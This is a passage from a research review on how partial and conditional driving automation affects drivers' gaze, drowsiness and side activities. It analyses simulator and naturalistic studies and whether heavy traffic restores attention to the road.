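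By contrast, automation improved following distance only in light traffic, where drivers with automation spent less time than manual drivers on course to hit the vehicle ahead within 20 seconds. In heavy traffic, the automated car and the manual drivers performed about equally, partly because the car could brake at no more than 0.2 g, which sometimes let the gap shrink well below its 1.5-second target.

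Traffic also changed the effect of automation on lane use and speed. In heavy traffic, manual drivers moved into the faster lanes to get past slower vehicles, while drivers with automation did this much less. Heavy traffic also slowed manual drivers more than drivers with automation.

Jamson and colleagues took the smaller drop in speed as a sign that automation could smooth the flow of traffic, but they concluded that their wider hypothesis about more efficient traffic remained unproven. The automation's speed limit is a simpler explanation for the smaller drop. Manual drivers averaged 72 mph across both traffic levels, so they must have driven faster than that in light traffic and had more speed to lose in heavy traffic. The simulation also contained only one car with this automation, and smoother traffic would require many.

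### Whether automation made following safer

The lower time-to-collision score in light traffic could partly reflect the drivers' lower speed. If a manual driver at 75 mph comes up behind a vehicle doing 65, the time-to-collision drops below the 20-second threshold when the gap reaches 89 metres, even if the driver is about to change lane. An automated car at 70 mph closes on the same vehicle half as fast and reaches the threshold only at 45 metres. It should already have slowed down by then, because its target gap at that speed is 47 metres.

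But Jamson and colleagues got almost the same results with thresholds of 2, 5 and 10 seconds. Ordinary approaches before overtaking are less likely to explain a difference at two seconds, so the automation may also have prevented some truly close approaches. The article gives percentages only for the 20-second threshold, which makes it hard to judge how many it prevented.

The longer journey also makes the improvement look slightly larger than it was. Over 20.4 miles, manual drivers spent about 85 seconds below the threshold and drivers with automation spent about 64, a reduction of 25%. The reduction is 30% when calculated from the shares of journey time.

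Jamson and colleagues found no evidence that automation increased the risk of rear-end collisions, even in heavy traffic. But the simulated traffic always stayed within the system's limits, so we can't tell from this result how safe the car would be if the vehicle ahead braked hard.

### The strength of the statistical evidence

Jamson and colleagues tested their results with an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between conditions with the random variation among drivers. It produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below .05.

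The experiment provides strong evidence that drivers look at the road less with automation (main effect, p < .00001). The evidence that heavy traffic restores some of that attention is only modest, because the interaction between automation and traffic density is only just statistically significant (p = .042).

The results also call for caution because Jamson and colleagues do not mention correcting for multiple tests. An analysis with two factors runs three tests, one for each factor and one for the interaction. If none of the effects is real, the chance that at least one test is significant by accident is about 14%, according to Cramer, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues (2014) in *Hidden Multiplicity in Exploratory Multiway ANOVA*. They reviewed a year of articles in six psychology journals and found that only about 1% of those that used such analyses had corrected for this.

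Cramer and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to order the three p-values and set stricter limits for the smaller ones. The smallest must be no higher than .0167, the next .025 and the last .05. Testing stops at the first p-value above its limit. Applying this to the Leeds interactions gives the following results.

| Interaction | Reported p-value | Result after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | .002 | Significant |
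| Time in the right lane | .020 | Significant |
| PERCLOS | .027 | Significant only if the p-value for traffic alone was .0167 or lower |
| Time-to-collision | .031 | Significant only if the p-value for traffic alone was .025 or lower |
| Percent road centre | .042 | Significant only if the p-value for traffic alone was .025 or lower |

The papers do not report the p-values for traffic, so the last three results may or may not hold. Even the overall increase in PERCLOS with automation (p = .018) depends on one of these unreported values. The evidence is therefore stronger for lanes and speed than for attention, drowsiness and following distance.

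This correction is meant for exploratory research, in which nobody has predicted a particular result. It is less appropriate for the attention interaction, because Jamson and colleagues had set out to learn whether drivers would recognise the extra demand of heavy traffic and cut back on side activities to supervise the automation better. An interaction that answers a question posed in advance is more credible than one found by searching through the data.

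Effect sizes don't settle the matter, and one of them differs between the papers. For the time-to-collision interaction, the 2011 paper gives an effect size of .22 and the 2013 article gives .08. The measure is partial eta squared, the share of the variation accounted for by an effect once the variation due to other effects has been set aside. For this design, it can be calculated from the test statistic F:

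partial eta squared = F ÷ (F + 48)

Both papers report an F of 4.65, which gives an effect size of .09. The 2013 figure is about right, and the .22 is probably a misprint. The same formula gives .08 for the attention interaction, slightly less than the .11 in both papers. Automation's overall effect on attention is much larger, at .57 by this formula and .63 as printed.

### Other explanations for the extra attention in heavy traffic

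Jamson and colleagues interpret the attention result as a sign that drivers take supervision more seriously when traffic requires it. This would be easier to confirm if they had reported film use separately for light and heavy traffic. Drivers who paused the film when the road became busy would have been choosing to supervise, while those who left it running but glanced up more often might have been acting less deliberately.

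Drivers may have looked up in heavy traffic because they felt the car slow down. The light traffic flowed steadily, but the heavy traffic kept changing speed, and the simulator's moving platform let drivers feel the automation brake. A driver who looks up because of the braking is responding to the automation after it has already reacted to the traffic. A driver supervising well would notice the slower vehicles first. Percent road centre cannot distinguish these cases because it measures total looking time without recording what prompted each look.

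Lane changes may have contributed too. Manual drivers used the faster lanes more in heavy traffic, so they probably checked their mirrors more, which lowers percent road centre. This could have offset extra attention to the vehicles ahead, leaving their percent road centre about the same in light and heavy traffic. Drivers with automation overtook less and would have needed fewer mirror checks, so the same extra attention would have raised their percent road centre.

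The drowsiness result may not be independent evidence that heavy traffic rouses drivers. Watching a film on the dashboard lowers a driver's eyelids, and PERCLOS can count lowered eyelids as closed. If drivers watched the film more in light traffic, their PERCLOS would have been higher there even if they were no sleepier. Schmidt, Laarousi and colleagues (2017) found in *Eye blink detection for different driver states in conditionally automated driving* that their systems detected blinks less accurately in conditional automation than in manual driving, even though the drivers had no film to watch.

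Abe's (2023) review, *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness*, found that PERCLOS is still one of the best-tested signs of drowsiness. It rises with lack of sleep both in simulators and on real roads. But it sometimes fails to detect moderate drowsiness, and Abe concluded that no single measure is ideal for drivers. Asking the Leeds drivers how sleepy they felt would have been a useful check.

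### What the results imply about underload

Jamson and colleagues concluded that their findings "may dampen some concerns over driver underload". They reasoned that drivers used their spare attention for entertainment, but turned back to the road and became more alert when traffic made supervision more demanding. A driver who can shift attention in this way does not need to stay busy all the time.

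Their two conditions were that manufacturers must build cars that give drivers good feedback about what the automation is doing, and that drivers must fully understand their duty to supervise. The experiment did not test either condition, because every driver had the same small panel, which showed only whether the system was on, and the same instructions, which did not strictly require supervision.

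The extra attention drivers paid in heavy traffic may still not have been enough. The 2013 article plots the four averages for percent road centre on a scale that starts at 40%, so the average for automation in light traffic must have been at least 40%. Since the two automated averages have a mean of 54%, the one for heavy traffic cannot have been above 68%. Even at 68%, drivers would have looked at the road centre less than the 74.5% recorded when they drove by hand. Nobody knows how much drivers need to look at the road to supervise the automation, and the answer probably depends on when they look as well as for how long.

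The best test would be whether drivers notice a problem and deal with it in time, but Jamson and colleagues did not stage any failures or emergencies. A driver could have ignored the road for the whole journey and still arrived safely. Drivers may have learned this during the drive. Jamson and colleagues suggest that people's confidence in the automation probably grew because it behaved well and nothing dangerous happened.

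The experiment's closest measure of workload was heart rate, and its closest measure of how well people supervised was where they looked. Both are indirect. The results show how drivers divided their attention, which is relevant to underload, but they do not show whether having little to do had impaired the drivers.

The results also cannot show which explanation for underload is correct. The explanations differ more clearly about what happens when a driver faces a sudden hazard after a quiet stretch, but no driver in the experiment did, and the traffic changed gradually, over 6.8 miles.

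The effect of the films is equally uncertain. Jamson and colleagues suggest that entertainment helped drivers offset some of the fatigue that automation causes, but everyone had access to it, so there was no comparison group that supervised without entertainment. Drivers were drowsier with automation than without it, despite the films. They might have been sleepier still with nothing to watch, or they might have stayed awake by paying attention to the road.

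Drivers might also have made different choices if the danger had been real. Jamson and colleagues accept that drivers may have switched on the automation because the experimenters asked them to, and that fewer might watch a film on a real motorway. They also warn against generalising from one design of automation. In 2013 they saw little alternative to using a simulator, because a comparable experiment on the road would have been too dangerous and hard to organise. Researchers have since observed drivers supervising production cars on public roads, and have tested the effect of traffic again.

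## Do drivers watch the road less as more driving is automated?

The main Leeds experiment compared driving by hand with a car that controlled both speed and steering, so the results cannot show which kind of automation lets drivers look away from the road. In the project's other experiment, Carsten and colleagues automated speed and steering one at a time. All 49 drivers first drove by hand. On the second drive, 25 had ACC but still steered, while the other 24 had a lane-keeping system but controlled their own speed. On the third drive, everyone had both systems.

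Each drive covered the same 55 miles of simulated motorway, about two-thirds of it gently curved, and took around 45 minutes. Drivers kept to the middle lane. They could eat, read, do a puzzle, listen to the radio or watch a film, and the experimenters recorded how long they spent on each.

### Automating speed and steering separately

The table shows the share of each drive during which a film was playing, and how much less drivers looked at the road centre as more of the driving was automated. The decreases are in standard deviations, so a decrease of 1 is about as large as the typical spread among drivers.

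| Measure | ACC first | Automatic steering first |
|---|---|---|
| Film playing, driving by hand | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Film playing, one task automated | 4.0% | 18.0% |
| Film playing, both tasks automated | 23.1% | 43.7% |
| Fall in road-centre gaze, by hand to one task | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Fall in road-centre gaze, one task to both | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Fall in road-centre gaze, by hand to both | 1.33 | 1.21 |

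Drivers looked at the road centre less with each step up in automation, but film use increased mainly when the car began to steer. With adaptive cruise control (ACC) alone, films played for just under two minutes of the drive, hardly longer than when people drove by hand. With automatic steering alone, they played for about eight minutes, up from less than one. Drivers in the steering group also ate on 22 occasions, up from 3 when driving by hand, and those in the ACC group ate on 17, up from 9.

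Carsten and colleagues concluded that drivers feel freer to turn their attention elsewhere when the car steers than when it controls speed. The gaze results support this less clearly than the film results do. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) reduced road-centre gaze by at least as much as automatic steering did. On the second drive, the steering group looked at the road 0.52 standard deviations less than the ACC group, but it had already looked 0.23 less when neither group had automation. Neither the gaze difference nor the film difference was statistically significant on that drive (p = .09 for both).

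Of the 24 people who never played a film, some had automatic steering first. Their road-centre gaze fell by 0.83 standard deviations when the car took over the steering and by only 0.25 more when it took over speed as well. This is another hint that steering is the main reason drivers keep looking ahead, but the statistical test implies that only five drivers in this subgroup had complete data.

An earlier experiment by Young and Stanton, from 1997, provides better support. It varied the order of the conditions, and drivers had a much lower workload with automatic steering alone than with adaptive cruise control alone.

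### Why steering requires looking ahead

Carsten and colleagues attribute this to how drivers use information when holding a speed and when steering. On an open motorway, drivers hold a speed mostly through feedback, noticing when the car has drifted from the chosen speed and correcting it. Steering also needs feedforward, which means turning the wheel before an error builds up, and drivers can do this only if they see the shape of the road ahead.

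Drivers also have less time to correct steering errors. On the tighter curves in this experiment, which had a radius of 750 metres, a car that went straight on at 70 mph would move 0.9 metres sideways in 1.2 seconds. That is roughly the space between a car and the edge of a motorway lane. The driver closing on a slower vehicle in the earlier time-to-collision example had more than ten seconds. Carsten and colleagues cite a 1996 study by van Winsum and Godthelp in which drivers on curves typically kept at least 2.5 to 2.9 seconds from the edge of the lane. A driver who watches a film for long stretches cannot maintain that margin.

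The argument is weaker when there is traffic close ahead. In this experiment, the lane in front was nearly always empty, and a vehicle appeared there only if drivers who controlled their own speed went over the limit. Drivers whose car steered for them therefore had little reason to look at the road. Behind a lorry or in stop-and-go traffic, controlling speed would also require frequent looks at the road, so automating it might let drivers look away about as much as automating steering does.

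### The fixed order of the drives

Carsten and colleagues gave everyone the drives in the same order to see how experience with one system carried over to a car with both, and to keep experience of automation from influencing how people drove manually. But because the level of automation changed with each of the three trips along the same road, its effects can't be separated from the effects of repeating the trip.

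Drivers may have become more comfortable about playing a film in a laboratory, as well as bored with the road. Average heart rates fell from 83 to 78 beats per minute with ACC and from 81 to 74 with automatic steering, possibly because the car did more of the work or because drivers had relaxed since the first drive. Tiredness is a less likely explanation, because PERCLOS did not rise consistently from one drive to the next.

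The order of the drives cannot explain why drivers played films more with automatic steering than with ACC, since both groups were on their second drive. It is also unlikely to explain the whole fall in how much drivers watched the road, because Jamson and colleagues varied the order in the main Leeds experiment and still found a large fall.

### Longer looks away on public roads

Looking away isn't dangerous in a simulator, so people might behave differently in real traffic. Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, filmed ten people who commuted in a Tesla Model S for a week on a busy interstate. They asked the drivers to use Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable with. Drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, their single glances were longer, and so was the longest total time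 they looked away during a cluster of glances.

An average can hide this kind of change. Suppose two drivers each look away for six seconds in a minute, one in a dozen half-second glances and the other all at once. Both have their eyes on the road 90% of the time, but at 70 mph the second driver travels 188 metres without looking at the road.

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* also reports that drivers' glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on than after they had switched it off. It is based on 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off themselves on a highway, with no emergency. Drivers made fewer glances at things relevant to driving with Autopilot on. The most frequent and longest glances away were down or at the centre of the dashboard for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds.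 Glances at the road were about as long in either mode.

Part of this difference may arise because people often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave the highway. They then have good reason to check the mirrors and ignore their phones, even if automation has no effect on their habits.

Morando, Victor and Dozza (2020), in *A Bayesian reference model for visual time-sharing behaviour*, found almost no effect of automation in periods when drivers kept switching their gaze between the road and something else. They identified 1,770 such periods, each with at least three glances away and no more than three seconds on the road between them, in eye-tracking recordings from ten Volvo V60s driven around western Sweden in 2014 and 2015. In these periods, drivers looked at the road 49% of the time when driving by hand and 48% with ACC and a lane keeping aid. The median glance away lasted 0.83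 seconds by hand and 0.85 with automation.

These results may not contradict the Tesla studies. Morando and colleagues measured how drivers divided their gaze once they had started switching, so automation could still have made them start more often. Only two of their 16 drivers contributed data both with and without automation, so differences between drivers could have hidden an effect. The steering system may also have done less than Autopilot. If it only intervened when the car drifted, the drivers still had to steer and needed to look at the road ahead to do so.

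### What to compare automated driving with

On public roads, drivers usually decide for themselves when to switch automation on. If they choose easy stretches, they may look away more because the driving is easy, whether or not the car is helping. To test this, researchers at the University of Utah filmed the 30 commuters who took the reaction tests described earlier. The filming covered the six to eight weeks the commuters spent with the cars, and on one randomly chosen day each week the researchers told them to leave the automation off.

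The researchers compared automated driving with two kinds of manual driving: stretches that people had chosen to drive by hand, and days when automation was unavailable. Coders watched 297 hours of video with the automation display covered and marked side activities and signs of tiredness such as yawning. Drivers texted more, did more side activities overall and looked more tired with automation on than when they had chosen to drive by hand. But they showed no more signs of tiredness with automation on than on days when it was unavailable, and the only clear difference in side activities was that they listened to the radio more.

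The likely reason is that drivers switched the automation off when conditions became difficult, and put their phones away at the same time. Much of the apparent effect of automation would then be due to easy driving conditions. However, the Utah coders recorded activities, not individual glances, so they could have missed drivers who texted equally often but looked at the phone for longer at a time.

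The same problem arose in a Dutch study, *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions* (Stapel, Happee and colleagues, 2022). The analysis covered ten people who drove a Tesla or BMW by hand for a month, then used its automation as they wished for two months or more. On highways, they turned their heads from side to side about as much with automation as during the manual month, but less than when they later chose to drive by hand. Without the manual month, the study would have suggested that automation reduced head turning, though the difference might only reflect when people chose to use it.

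Head movement is a poor substitute for gaze because drivers can look down at a phone by moving only their eyes. Stapel and colleagues trained software to infer where a driver was looking from head position, but abandoned it after it was right only 69% of the time. They also describe a larger 2018 study, in which Russell and colleagues observed 120 drivers over four weeks in cars with ACC and lane keeping. Those drivers spent about 60% of the time on side activities with or without automation, and the share of time they looked away from the road was also the same in both cases.

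### Road type, driver monitoring and instructions

Most of these studies took place largely on motorways. Anderson, Glaser and Klauer of Virginia Tech (2024) studied roads where other traffic can join or cross at junctions, in *Evaluation of Eyes Off Road During L2 Activation on Uncontrolled Access Roadways*. They used existing recordings of everyday driving to compare periods when Level 2 automation was on with periods when it was available but off, matched on criteria such as the time of day. With automation on, drivers looked away from the road more often and for more time in total, and both their average and longest glances away were longer. They also looked away more at speeds below 37 mph.

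Matching makes the comparison fairer, but the recordings may not have captured every reason drivers had for switching the automation on. The finding is worrying because these roads have more to watch for than a motorway does, but it may apply to only a small part of all driving. In the study by Stapel and colleagues, drivers used automation less than 8% of the time on roads with speed limits below 70 km/h, compared with around 60% on highways.

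Drivers who let go of the wheel do not necessarily look away from the road. General Motors' Super Cruise, a Level 2 system for mapped highways, allows hands-free driving but uses a camera to check which way the driver's head is facing. *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, by Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, describes a study that lent 14 people a Cadillac with this system for a month each in 2018 and 2019. The researchers recorded 265 occasions when the system switched itself off and could analyse 187 of them. Drivers had both hands off the wheel for 78% of the ten seconds before it switched off. In the last five seconds, 83% of their glances were still at the road, 8% were at the instrument panel, and 5% were down or at the centre of the dashboard.

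In the five seconds after Super Cruise switched off, the share of glances at the road fell to 68% and the share at the instrument panel rose to 27%, presumably because drivers wanted to know what had happened. The camera may have kept drivers watching the road before the switch-off, but Gershon and colleagues can't establish this because they had no comparison with manual driving or with a hands-free car that lacked a camera. Some switch-offs also happened because the car had reached something like roadworks, which would have drawn the driver's eyes to the road anyway.

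How much drivers watch the road also depends on what they believe they have to do. Carsten and colleagues supplied films and told people that the automation was completely reliable, whereas the Utah commuters had agreed to obey traffic law in a car they were driving to work. Drivers may look away even more when they think the car can manage alone. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) report in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* that, in a 2024 study by Pipkorn and colleagues, gaze on the road fell from 75.4% in manual driving to 41.2% when the car drove itself.

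Cai and colleagues' own experiment suggests that drivers who look away from the road are not always neglecting their task. They put 34 people in a simulator with conditional automation and gave them no side activities. While the car was driving, participants spent long periods looking at a tablet that showed the speed limit, upcoming hazards and how well the car could sense its surroundings. For a driver who has to supervise the car, looking at such a display can be part of the task. The same may be true of some of the time the Tesla commuters spent looking at the instrument panel.

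### Changes over weeks of use

Drivers who are new to automation may watch it closely at first and relax once nothing goes wrong. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 29 people who each borrowed a Volvo S90 for four weeks between 2016 and 2019. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, ran the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The car had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel, and drivers could use it whenever they liked. Coders recorded activities that occupy the eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating and grooming.

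Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups: A before both updates, B between them and C after both. The percentages below show how much of their time on motorway-type roads drivers spent on each activity.

| Group and period | Driving by hand | With Pilot Assist | Hours recorded with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
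| A, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B fit the expected pattern. At first they spent less time on other activities with Pilot Assist than when driving by hand, and by the second fortnight they spent more. But the later figures come from very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in that fortnight, so the 24.7% of the time it spent on other activities is around nine minutes across ten people, and a few long snacks could account for much of it. The increase in group A was not statistically significant.

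Drivers in group C often did other things while driving from the start, and this changed little. Their version of Pilot Assist kept steering in more places, and their training emphasised its benefits, while the training for groups A and B focused more on its limits. They also drove more than twice as far on these roads, so they may have got used to the system within days. Their figures include a good deal of time spent holding a phone, which drivers can do without looking at it.

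Drivers in group A also had their hands off the wheel more over time when using Pilot Assist, from 0.5% of the time in the first fortnight to 6.2% in the second. When they drove without it in the second fortnight, the figure was 0.6%. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, which used an earlier version of this group's data, reported that drivers were more than 12 times as likely to let go with Pilot Assist as without it. In the 2024 analysis, the odds were 17 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 88. An increase is likely, but its size is very uncertain because there were so few drivers.

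*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), from the same two institutions, followed 14 people who were new to Autopilot and borrowed a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car reminded drivers to hold the wheel when it sensed no turning force. Initial reminders rose from 262 per 1,000 miles in the first week to 331 in the fourth. In the seconds around these reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Drivers also spent more time looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving. But the researchers coded behaviour only around the reminders, and could not see where the driver was looking in about a third of cases, so the change over whole journeys may have been smaller.

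These trends may reflect growing trust in the automation, but people also get used to a borrowed car and its cameras. The Utah drivers used their phones more as the weeks went by, and the increase was similar with the automation on or off. They texted unusually little in the first week, perhaps because they were still trying to behave well. Drivers in Reagan and colleagues' groups A and C also did more side activities by hand in the second fortnight.

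The Utah cars warned drivers who put too little force on the wheel or, in one model, looked away. The increase in these warnings still suggests that people supervised less closely over time, even though their side activities grew no faster with automation than without it. Stapel and colleagues found no lasting change in head movement over 12 weeks of access to automation, but this measure is coarse and could easily miss longer glances at a phone. Twelve weeks is also short compared with the years people keep a car, so these trials cannot show whether drivers settle into a stable habit or watch the road less and less.

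## Does heavy traffic bring attention back to the road?

With the automation on, drivers in the main Leeds experiment looked at the road centre more in heavy traffic than in light. If the same happens on real roads, drivers might supervise when it matters most, even if they watch films the rest of the time. Later studies partly support this, finding that drivers look up more when their car's speed keeps changing or when they are following another vehicle. But a busier road doesn't always have this effect, and drivers may look away more in slow queues.

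### Changing speed in a car with conditional automation

The closest thing to a test on a real motorway also came from Leeds. In *Drivers' engagement in NDRTs during automated driving linked to travelling speed*, Liu, Madigan and colleagues (2024) analysed videos of people in a Level 3 test car on a 95-kilometre stretch of motorway outside a busy European city. The car could steer, keep its distance, change lanes and overtake at up to 110 km/h, and drivers did not have to supervise it. On the first of three drives, the experimenters told drivers they could do whatever they liked while the car was driving. On the third, they encouraged drivers to read or use a phone. A safety driver with a second steering wheel and pedals sat beside them.

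Because of privacy rules, the researchers had no usable video of the road, so they inferred traffic conditions from the car's speed. A low average speed over a minute suggested dense traffic. Speed that varied widely within that minute (a high standard deviation) suggested that the car kept braking and accelerating. The researchers then counted and timed the driver's glances from a phone, laptop or magazine to the road or dashboard. They had 425 minutes of side activities from 32 drivers, and in 107 of those minutes the driver never looked up.

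Drivers looked up more often, and for longer, when the speed varied more. When the standard deviation of speed was 10 km/h higher, they made about 40% more glances. Liu and colleagues describe this effect as 0.34 more glances, but that figure is on their model's logarithmic scale. Each extra 1 km/h of standard deviation also added 0.11 seconds to the average glance, which lasted about three seconds. Average speed mattered much less, with no clear effect on the number of glances and only 0.03 seconds added to their length for every 10 km/h slower. Slowing from 110 km/h to 30 km/h would add about a quarter of a second.

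This suggests that drivers respond to changes in speed more than to traffic density itself. Liu and colleagues think drivers look up to find out why the car has slowed down or sped up. The same could be true of the original experiment.

The study provides less evidence about whether traffic stops drivers from starting a side activity. Of 129 recordings, the researchers dropped 57 because the driver did no side activity and 23 because the driver did one only briefly. Some of those drivers may have put their phones away because the road was busy. The researchers also used only automated stretches longer than five minutes, although the average stretch lasted about two minutes, so they may have missed the most disrupted traffic.

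### Following another vehicle and driving in the dark

*A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation* (Morando, Victor and Dozza, 2019) examined glances in Swedish recordings of Volvo drivers. The drivers looked at the road ahead more when following another vehicle than on an open road, less with ACC and a lane keeping aid than without them, and less in daylight than at night, according to the summary in *Drivers' response to attentional demand in automated driving* (Morando, 2019), a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology.

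In the Swedish study, Morando concluded that drivers adapted to other vehicles and to darkness whether or not the automation was on. In the Leeds study, traffic changed how much drivers looked at the road only when they had automation. Morando's result suggests that the extra attention is more an ordinary driving habit that continues under automation than a special effort to supervise.

However, following another vehicle doesn't necessarily mean driving in heavy traffic, since a driver could be behind a single lorry on an otherwise empty motorway. The eye tracker distinguished only between glances at the road ahead and glances elsewhere, so checking a mirror counted the same as reading a message. All the drivers worked for Volvo and may have known more about the systems than most people.

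### Simulator drives without films

In an experiment at the University of Liège, Halin, Deliège and colleagues (2025) found no increase in road-centre gaze on busier roads. For *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction*, they had 29 people drive the same route six times, at three levels of difficulty: light traffic, medium traffic, and medium traffic with roadworks. Drivers could switch adaptive cruise control on or off freely but always had to steer. On half the drives they also did mental arithmetic.

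Without the arithmetic, percent road centre with ACC on was 78.9% at the easiest level, 78.5% at the next and 75.8% at the hardest. With ACC off, it was about 73% at every level. The differences between levels were not statistically significant, and any trend with ACC on was downward. Gaze spread more vertically on the hardest route, so drivers may have changed where they looked without looking at the road centre more.

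This is weak evidence against the Leeds finding, because drivers who have to steer already have a strong reason to look ahead. The traffic was never heavy, and Halin and colleagues counted gaze inside a rectangle 20° wide and 15° high, which could hide small changes. Their drivers also had no films to watch, so heavy traffic would have little effect on them if it works mainly by making people stop watching something else.

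Researchers at the University of Iowa had 24 people supervise a Level 2 system in a moving simulator for most of an hour. The drive took them through six stretches of congested highway at about 55 mph and six traffic jams at about 22 mph. The researchers told them to monitor the road, but also gave them a strong reason to look away by asking them to deal with emails on a phone and paying them according to how many they handled correctly.

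The researchers divided the gaze recordings into 30-second segments and sorted them into four patterns, from almost constant attention to the phone to attention mainly on the road. In one of the traffic jams, some drivers looked at the phone nearly all the time, while others spent long periods looking ahead or out of the left window. At the end of the drive, the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing a dead deer that the automation did not detect. None of the drivers had shown the most attentive pattern just before this, and the three who took longest to look up hit the deer.

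The main article does not compare gaze in the jams with gaze in the faster traffic, so it does not show whether density or speed matters more. It does show that drivers can neglect the road on a drive full of traffic if they have enough incentive. The participants were paid for each email they answered, which is true of few real drivers, though many feel some pressure to reply.

### Fast traffic and slow queues

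Dense traffic can move at nearly the speed limit or hardly at all, and drivers may treat the two very differently. Liu and colleagues cite several studies that found people driving manually are more likely to make calls or handle their phones when traffic has stopped than when it is moving fast. In a queue, the car travels only a short distance during a glance away, and a mistake is less likely to be serious.

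Ebel, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?*, studied how speed affects glances at a car's touchscreen. They analysed 10,139 periods of touchscreen use from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars, which employees also drove for leisure. The table shows typical values for straight roads, calculated from the coefficients of their statistical models. A long glance lasts more than two seconds.

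| Speed | Average glance, by hand | Average glance, Level 2 | Periods with a long glance, by hand | Periods with a long glance, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 km/h | 1.34 s | 1.57 s | 37% | 61% |
| 50–100 km/h | 1.25 s | 1.56 s | 29% | 65% |
| Over 100 km/h | 1.21 s | 1.43 s | 25% | 52% |

Drivers took shorter glances at the screen at high speed, but automation had a larger effect than speed. Even above 100 km/h, Level 2 drivers typically looked at the screen for longer than manual drivers did at low speed. Despite the shorter glances at high speed, a Level 2 driver travels 48 metres during an average glance at 120 km/h, compared with 13 metres at 30 km/h.

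Ebel and colleagues recorded speed but not traffic, so a slow car could have been in a queue or on a quiet city street. They also left out stationary cars, so the figures don't cover the moments when drivers might feel freest to look away. Only 714 of the periods involved Level 2.

These results and those of Liu and colleagues, who found slightly longer glances away from the side activity at low speeds, could both be true, although they seem to conflict. One group measured glances at the screen and the other measured glances away from it. A driver in a queue could make both kinds of glance longer by switching between the screen and the road less often. The level of automation also differed, and the effect of average speed in the Level 3 car was tiny.

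Slow queues matter because drivers often use automation in them. In the Dutch study of Tesla and BMW drivers, Stapel and colleagues found that Level 2 use on highways peaked in stop-and-go traffic below 30 km/h and again above 80 km/h. Between those speeds, BMW drivers often kept the steering support on but controlled the speed themselves. The researchers took this as a sign that these drivers disliked or distrusted ACC in dense traffic. They also cite a 2016 study by Naujoks and others in which drivers with more experience of automation did more side activities, especially at low speeds.

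Attention may therefore be low on a quiet road, higher in dense traffic that is still moving fast, and low again in a queue. This pattern is plausible but unproven, because none of these studies measured attention in all three conditions in the same supervising drivers. The Leeds experiment compared only two levels of flow, and its result should not be extended to traffic jams.

### Why drivers might look up

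One explanation is that drivers judge heavy traffic to be riskier and decide to watch the road. Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025) built a computer model of a driver who makes this kind of judgement in *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*. While the simulated driver looks at a screen, its estimate of what the car is doing becomes less certain. It continually weighs the benefit of finishing the on-screen task against the growing danger, and looks up when watching the road becomes worth more. With lane centring on, the simulated driver has learned to tolerate more uncertainty, so it looks away for longer.

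A simplified version of this idea is:

length of a glance away = uncertainty the driver will tolerate ÷ uncertainty gained per second

If a driver tolerates 4 units of uncertainty, and uncertainty grows by 2 units per second on a quiet road, the driver looks away for two seconds. If automation raises the tolerance to 6 units, the glance lasts three seconds. If traffic then makes uncertainty grow by 3 units per second, the glance falls back to two seconds. In a slow queue, uncertainty may grow slowly again, which would explain why attention might not rise steadily with traffic density. However, the model of Jokinen and colleagues covers speed, curves and lane keeping but not the gap to other vehicles, so applying it to traffic is an extrapolation.

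Occlusion experiments, which block drivers' view for short periods, provide more direct evidence that drivers can plan when to look. *A Review of Occlusion as a Tool to Assess Attentional Demand* reports that drivers who control the blocking themselves spend less of the time without vision at higher speeds, in narrower lanes and on sharper curves. Nothing they see can prompt them to look again while their view is blocked, so the decision must come largely from what they expect, though the feel of the car may also play a part.

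But drivers do not always act on what they know about risk. Ebel and colleagues cite a 2017 report by Carsten and others in which drivers stopped easy side activities when driving became more demanding but continued harder ones. They also cite work by Liang and others in which drivers avoided starting a task just before driving became harder but did not delay starting one when driving was already hard. If the same is true of automated driving, drivers might delay starting a film as they enter heavy traffic, but might not once they have been in it for a while.

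A second explanation is that moving vehicles catch the driver's eye involuntarily. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a simulator study of manual driving, suggests that this may redirect attention more than increase it. When the researchers raised the penetration of automated trucks from 20% to 80%, trucks' share of all gaze at vehicles rose from 21% to 74%. Trucks drew glances even when drivers were not following them. But the total share of gaze on vehicles hardly changed, going from 43% to 40%.

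Swedish drivers watched the road more at night, which also fits poorly with visual capture, because darkness hides most of what might catch the eye. The finding fits better with uncertainty about what lies ahead, but darkness also hides roadside scenery, which leaves drivers with fewer reasons to look away.

Drivers may also look up because they feel their own car slow down. Morando examined moments in everyday driving when ACC braked hard or a collision warning sounded, and found that drivers were generally already looking ahead. The likely cues were the growing image of the vehicle in front, its brake lights and the feeling of ACC braking. This agrees with the results from the Leeds test car, where changes in speed had a larger effect than average speed.

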